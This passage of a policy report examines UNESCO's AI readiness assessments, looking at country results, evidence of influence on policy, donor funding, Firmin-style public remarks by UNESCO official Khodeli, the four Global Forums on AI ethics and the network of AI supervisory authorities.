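| Chile (2023) | Ministries share data poorly; far less high-speed internet in rural areas; research spending of 0.34% of GDP | Stronger data protection and cybersecurity laws; supervised trials of new AI systems; AI strategies for municipalities; a body to oversee AI policy | An updated national AI policy and an AI bill, both in May 2024 |
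| Indonesia (by 2025) | Research spending of 0.2% of GDP; a need for 9 million more technology workers by 2030 | More investment in researchers and data scientists | Unclear |
| India (February 2026) | No comprehensive review of gaps in the law; a risk of greater inequality, especially for informal workers | A legal review; better coordination between central and state governments; training for workers; wider access to good datasets | No new law or institution documented so far |
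| El Salvador (2026) | Unequal access to technology | More people in science and technology education; benefits for rural as well as urban areas | A National AI Strategy with the same priorities |

El Salvador's report is notably positive. The assessors found a strong legal framework, including data protection and cybersecurity laws, and described AI already being used in health care, legal processes and government records. The national AI agency helped produce the report, so readers might want an independent assessment of how well those laws work in practice.

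Some of the coverage also treats the RAM as a ranking, despite Khodeli's remark on the subject. In their headlines, TNO describes the Netherlands as scoring well and Jeke describes Zimbabwe as taking the lead. Digital Watch calls El Salvador a regional leader in readiness indicators.

In Georgia, the consultancy PMCG carried out the assessment with EU funding, and the country report is on UNESCO's website. Luka Begiashvili, its author, presented the findings in Tbilisi in April 2026 to an audience that included banks, technology companies and universities. The discussion was mostly about collaboration and building skills gradually, and PMCG doesn't mention a new law, strategy or institution in its account. PMCG is also running Ukraine's assessment, which is less advanced. PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes a steering committee from government, universities, business and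 civil society, and plans for three reports. A Ukrainian deputy minister said the recommendations would help the state renew its AI policy.

Other UNESCO staff represented the organisation at the launches in New Delhi and Kyiv and at the forum in Tbilisi. Khodeli may well have supervised this work as head of the unit, but no account of these assessments credits him with a finding or a recommendation.

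### Did the assessments change policy?

Chile offers the best evidence that an assessment can influence policy. ILIA reports that the updated national AI policy incorporated all the assessment's recommendations. Etcheverry, the science minister at the time, said they had helped the government focus the update, particularly on social and cultural effects, ethical principles and transparency. She also said the findings had been used in the AI bill, which classifies AI systems by level of risk.

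But Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, and the assessment was designed from the start to support the update. José Guridi, a co-founder of Foresight, said the assessment and the update had coincided. So the assessment probably affected the new policy's content, but not whether Chile would have one. Etcheverry and Guridi also had a stake in the project's success. Comparing drafts from before and after the assessment would provide stronger evidence than their statements.

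The order of events is odder in Egypt. The communications ministry launched its report in September 2025, with EU funding, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Launches First AI Readiness Assessment Report with UNESCO and EU Support* (2025). Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* (2025) describes the report's recommendations as part of Egypt's second national AI strategy, but the government had launched that strategy in January 2025. Officials may have used early drafts of the report, or the assessors may have endorsed what the strategy already contained.

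Uganda was likewise drafting a strategy before its assessment was complete. Participants validated the draft report in May 2026, and the findings will inform the strategy, according to the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Government of Uganda and UNESCO Validate Uganda’s AI Readiness Report* (2026). Cambodia had a report but had not finalised its strategy when an OECD database of AI policies published its entry for *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

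A government that is writing a strategy is the most likely to read a list of gaps, so this pattern isn't necessarily a weakness. But it makes a strategy published after an assessment weak evidence that the assessment made a difference, because governments interested enough to request an assessment would often have written a strategy anyway. Similar work by other UN bodies makes it harder still to tell how much credit UNESCO deserves. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 similar national assessments that the UN's development agency completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way.

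UNESCO doesn't separate these influences in its own claims. According to the Saudi news site Ajel, its Director-General, Khaled El-Anany, said in 2026 that countries were increasingly turning the Recommendation's principles into policies, strategies and institutions. That may be true, but he didn't say how many would have done so without UNESCO.

There doesn't seem to be an independent evaluation of the readiness programme. The closest thing is an assessment of UNESCO as a whole by MOPAN (2025), a network of mostly donor governments that examines international organisations. MOPAN praised UNESCO's policy advice as high-quality and found that it had become better at influencing policy, but that it needed indicators of what changes as a result of its work to measure its performance properly. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2026), which reviews UN agencies, found that UNESCO's evaluation practices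 had improved but that it did not yet use the findings systematically in planning.

An evaluator would also struggle to measure progress with the RAM alone. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classifies it as a diagnostic process for one country, not a fixed set of criteria for comparing policies. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) might be more suitable. It draws on the Recommendation, and its researchers record separately whether a country has a framework and whether the country implements it. An evaluator could use such data to compare countries before and after a readiness assessment, ideally alongside similar countries that never had one.

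### Consultants, donors and follow-up

When outside consultants write the reports, much of what they learn may leave with them. A consultant who depends on UNESCO for pay and on the ministry for cooperation may also hesitate to write a harsh report.

The worry about outsiders applies only to some countries. Foresight is a Chilean firm, and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who heads Makerere University's AI lab, led Uganda's assessment. According to TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation, a local team under Maricarmen Sequera coordinated Paraguay's assessment with technical support from UNESCO's staff. Local experts are more likely to be around when the government starts on the recommendations, but they don't solve the problem of independence. Namibia's NCRST, for instance, coordinates the country's research system and leads its work on AI, and it also co-produced the report on the country's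 readiness.

Donors pay for much of the programme. According to UNESCO, projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, cover 15 countries, those funded by Japan cover 24, and a European Commission project covers 18. If none of these overlap, that makes 57 of the more than 70 countries. Without this money, many poorer countries would probably not have had an assessment. But it comes in projects with end dates, while a data protection law or a new regulator can take many years. Donors also have their own uses for the results. PMCG writes that the findings from Georgia help the EU tailor its support to the gaps. This could benefit Georgia by connecting the report to a possible source of funding, but it also gives the EU a say in which gaps come first.

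UNESCO has taken some steps to address the complaint that reports lead nowhere. The Indian report assigns responsibilities to particular institutions, so people can at least ask the right office what it has done. The latest McGovern project includes follow-up support for countries that have finished their assessments. These are sensible, but their effect will depend on whether UNESCO later checks what each country has done. A short public update on each country, listing which recommendations the government has carried out, rejected or postponed, would cost little compared with the original assessment.

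## What has Khodeli argued in public and around the Global Forum?

Shortly after the Global Forum in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024, Khodeli told UN News that everyone should share in the benefits of AI and that poorer countries should help decide how the world governs it. In a second interview, at the Bangkok forum in June 2025, he talked mostly about what governments can learn from one another. Apart from his remarks in Jakarta and on Zambia, these interviews are the main public record of his views.

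There is little record of what Khodeli said at his other appearances. In 2023 he was on a panel at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on digital development, with a vice president of Intel and others. In its description of the session, included in ITU's *WSIS Action Lines C10*, UNESCO complained that companies had released tools such as ChatGPT with little effective assessment of their ethical impact, but there doesn't seem to be a transcript of Khodeli's own remarks. MWC Barcelona lists him as a speaker, and the speaker page for the May 2025 conference lists him on a panel about the privacy of brain data, but neither records what he said.

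### Fair access to AI's benefits

In the 2024 interview, Khodeli called the digital divide "a big part" of the Recommendation. He said UNESCO is based on the idea that the fruits of scientific progress "should be equitably divided amongst all peoples", and argued that this idea applies to AI because AI could do a lot for social and economic development.

Few governments would disagree with the principle, but it doesn't settle who pays or who gives anything up. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, and UNESCO can't make them lower their prices or serve countries where most people are offline. Khodeli didn't propose a way to fund wider access in either interview.

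UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more specific at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. According to UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, he wanted guaranteed access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. These are only requests, since a Secretary-General can't bind companies either.

In Bangkok, Khodeli acknowledged that wider access means more data centres, and that AI infrastructure currently consumes a lot of resources. He called for new systems that need less. He was talking about the environment, but such systems could also help poorer countries because they would be cheaper to run. The environmental gain is less certain, since people may use AI much more if it is cheaper.

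### A say for poorer countries

Khodeli also argued in 2024 that a discussion of ethical AI shouldn't cover only the technologically advanced countries whose companies wield these tools. He wanted to reach out to the global south, "to involve them in this conversation about the global governance of AI". He presented this mainly as a matter of fairness, but there is also a practical reason to do it, since the developers of the Senegalese farming tools could have learned from farmers what their data was missing.

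UN Geneva (2025) cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries belonged to none of the significant recent international initiatives on AI governance. Only seven countries, all of them rich, belonged to every one. UN Geneva also describes a General Assembly meeting in September 2025 as the first time that all 193 UN members would have a say in international AI governance. That is a little unfair to UNESCO, since nearly all of them had adopted its Recommendation four years earlier.

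One objection is that inclusive bodies are slow. Guterres first called for AI rules at the General Assembly in 2017, and the Global Dialogue first met nine years later. UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said in September 2026 that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI. The Recommendation took only two years, probably because it doesn't bind governments. A treaty with real obligations for the developers of the most capable systems would be much harder to negotiate.

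A more serious objection is that a few companies and states control those systems, regardless of who takes part in the discussions. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, made a similar point at the Global Dialogue, arguing that the huge investment advanced AI requires creates dangerous concentrations of power, according to The Messenger's *Kavelashvili Addresses UN's First AI Governance Forum, Meets Guterres in Geneva* (2026). He proposed a "solid international legal architecture", which sounds considerably stronger than a voluntary recommendation.

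A seat at UNESCO gives Malawi almost no influence over what an American or Chinese company trains. It may give Malawi more influence over how people use AI in Malawi, because the government can pass a data protection law or refuse to buy a system, and can learn from others how to do both. So participation seems more useful for rules on the use of AI than on its development. Khodeli didn't respond to either objection in the two interviews.

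### National capacity

Much of what Khodeli said in Bangkok implies that a country needs its own skills and institutions before it can benefit from AI or help govern it, though he didn't say so outright. Singh (2025), in *UNESCO 'India Collaborate on AI's Social Impact*, a report for the news agency PTI, quotes him as saying that UNESCO was "learning a lot about what works to promote AI and what doesn't work" from the readiness assessments. UNESCO would share these lessons among its members.

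His main example was India, which he called one of the top innovators in both technology and policy. He said that UNESCO was recording the country's good practices so that others could replicate them. In his view, policy should direct AI towards the public good and create conditions for investment and growth. He added that UNESCO wants engineers to consider ethics while designing systems. With the Recommendation adopted, he thought the time for discussing the ethical framework had passed and that it was "time now for action to demonstrate AI impact."

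(The article wrongly says that UNESCO held the AI summits in the United Kingdom and South Korea, so its paraphrases of Khodeli deserve a bit more caution than its direct quotations.)

Most of the countries UNESCO advises would struggle to follow India's example, because India has a very large technology workforce and a government able to run its own AI programme. Khodeli also praised India for "exporting its talent" to big technology companies around the world. Losing engineers to foreign companies hurts a smaller country that has few of them, and the readiness assessments repeatedly show a shortage of skilled people.

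Singh also reports him as saying that the ethics policy is universally valid and that countries everywhere pursue it. Universal validity is a defensible moral claim, but the claim that countries everywhere pursue the policy is too strong if it refers to practice, since well over a hundred Member States hadn't started a readiness assessment.

Without computing power, a country with good laws, a trained civil service and a national strategy might still rent all of its AI from abroad on terms it can't negotiate. A readiness assessment doesn't provide that computing power, so someone could also object that this kind of capacity changes little. But a country that buys all its AI from abroad has, if anything, a greater need for officials who can write a contract and check what they have bought.

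Gabon has made modest progress. It carried out its assessment in 2024, according to SUFE's *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026), a Chinese university's repost of a UNESCO article. The assessment's recommendations have since helped structure a national strategy, which was still being prepared in April 2026. They also helped create a national technical committee on AI, but they have not brought additional computers.

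### What the four Global Forums produced

The Global Forum is UNESCO's main conference on the Recommendation. GCED Clearinghouse describes it as a platform to help all Member States implement the text by exchanging experience with AI policies and institutions. Ministers, officials, researchers, companies and civil society groups attend. Its results are mostly tools, networks and statements, because it is not a negotiating body like the General Conference.

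The first forum, in Prague in December 2022, launched the RAM and the EIA. This is arguably still the most important result of the four forums, because all the country assessments depend on it.

The second Global Forum took place near Kranj on 5 and 6 February 2024, under the title "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance", according to UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It launched the network of advisers and produced an agreement in which Microsoft and others committed to developing AI ethically. UN News asked Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice president, what that meant in practice. She described the company's office of responsible AI, set up in 2019, and its "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system do harmful things so that the company can fix the problem. She also said Microsoft doesn't necessarily share exactly how its technology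 works, but wants to have the same principles as its competitors.

These are real safeguards, but Microsoft had its office five years before the agreement. Snapp didn't name anything the company would do differently because it had signed. The agreement may have put some pressure on companies without such an office, but her answer isn't evidence of that.

Bangkok hosted the third forum from 24 to 27 June 2025. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* reports that UNESCO launched two networks there, one for supervisory authorities and one for civil society and academia. It puts attendance at over 1,200 participants from 88 countries, while IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) puts it at more than 2,700 from 90. IRCAI's figure is probably more reliable, since the centre works under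 UNESCO's auspices and ran the forum's call for research papers with it. The lower figure may leave out some group, such as people who joined online.

The forum also let governments compare their assessments, the kind of exchange Khodeli was promoting. He told PTI that close to 50 countries had sent ministerial-level officials to its brainstorming sessions. ANTARA's *Indonesia shares AI-RAM insights at UNESCO Global Forum* (2025) reports that Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, spoke at a session on how to turn a readiness assessment into stronger institutions and skills. Researchers presented their work at a separate workshop, and UNESCO later published 36 of their abstracts.

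Riyadh hosted the fourth forum from 14 to 17 September 2026. Xinhua's Arabic report on the opening, *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), mentions 1,200 participants and more than 30 sessions. The main documented result is a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation on AI ethics. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), the statement followed a closed ministerial meeting, and more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended the forum.

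It is unclear how many of those governments support the statement. The newspaper attributes it only to Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE, an AI ethics research centre. Abdullah Alghamdi, who co-chaired the meeting with Regnér, heads the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) and chairs ICAIRE's board, so he had a leading role in two of the three parties. A statement in the name of all the ministers present would have carried more weight.

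Khodeli was at the Bangkok forum, and UN News interviewed him as a participant in the Slovenia forum. But no available programme confirms that he spoke in a session at any of the four forums. The 16 September timetable in the UN's *4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't name any speakers.

### The network of supervisory authorities

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS) is the outcome of the forum most likely to affect enforcement, because some of its members can act against companies in their own countries. It grew partly out of the EU-funded supervision project. On 24 June 2025, two days before the official launch, existing members met privately in Bangkok to discuss priorities, according to CNPD (2025), Luxembourg's data protection authority.

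SUFE's article describes the network as open to bodies that deal with AI regulation, data protection, digital governance, cybersecurity or the oversight of innovation. Members exchange experience and get access to specialised resources. UNESCO hopes their approaches to regulation will converge over time. The network does not appear to have the power to investigate a company or overrule a member. Its value depends on whether members share what they find, for example after one of them has examined a chatbot.

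The network's membership is uneven. UNESCO held an information session in Libreville, Gabon, on 31 March 2026, partly because it wanted more African members. Stéphane Nze-Nguema of UNESCO's office there said that Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join. This means the network still had no members from French-speaking Africa nine months after its launch. Khodeli had described the same gap in participation in 2024. One likely reason is that many countries don't yet have an authority that could join, so participation does depend on capacity here.

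The network's members have elected CNPD as co-chair alongside SDAIA, according to CNPD's *Announcement* (2026), so the network has one leader from Europe and one from outside it. But SDAIA is an unusual supervisor because it also promotes AI. In his speech at the Riyadh forum, Alghamdi mentioned Saudi Arabia's new framework for managing AI risks and a national programme that had taught the basics of AI to more than a million people. An authority that does both jobs may find it hard to be strict with projects its own government favours.

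### Saudi Arabia as host

Saudi Arabia is an awkward host because it is an absolute monarchy, while the Recommendation rests on human rights and rules out using AI for mass surveillance. Hosting such an event also brings prestige. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, the Saudi culture minister, Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, said hosting reflected the kingdom's advanced international position and its commitment to responsible AI.

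As more concrete evidence of that commitment, Alghamdi pointed to a 2021 personal data protection law and to 2022 ethics principles that follow the Recommendation. Neither directly addresses the worry about surveillance, which concerns the state's own use of AI. According to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), he also said that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. That is reasonable advice on matters such as languages or school curricula, but a government could also use it to excuse weak protection of human rights.

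There is still a decent case for meeting in Riyadh. UNESCO includes nearly every country, so it can't meet only in liberal democracies, and a government that hosts the forum gives its critics a standard to hold it to. Khodeli's argument for involving more countries might also apply to the choice of host, but he hasn't said so on record.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

None of Khodeli's recorded remarks deal with catastrophic risks from AI or with humans losing control of it. PTI paraphrases him as saying that the technology is "predictable and beyond human brain revolution", but the sentence is garbled and comes in a passage about the environment, so it is not good evidence of his views on whether people can control AI.

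At the forum in Riyadh, Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, said the meeting came amid growing concern about AI safety and oversight of AI's increasing capabilities. Khodeli's two interviews were mostly about the digital divide and India, so his silence on the subject doesn't show whether he shares that concern.
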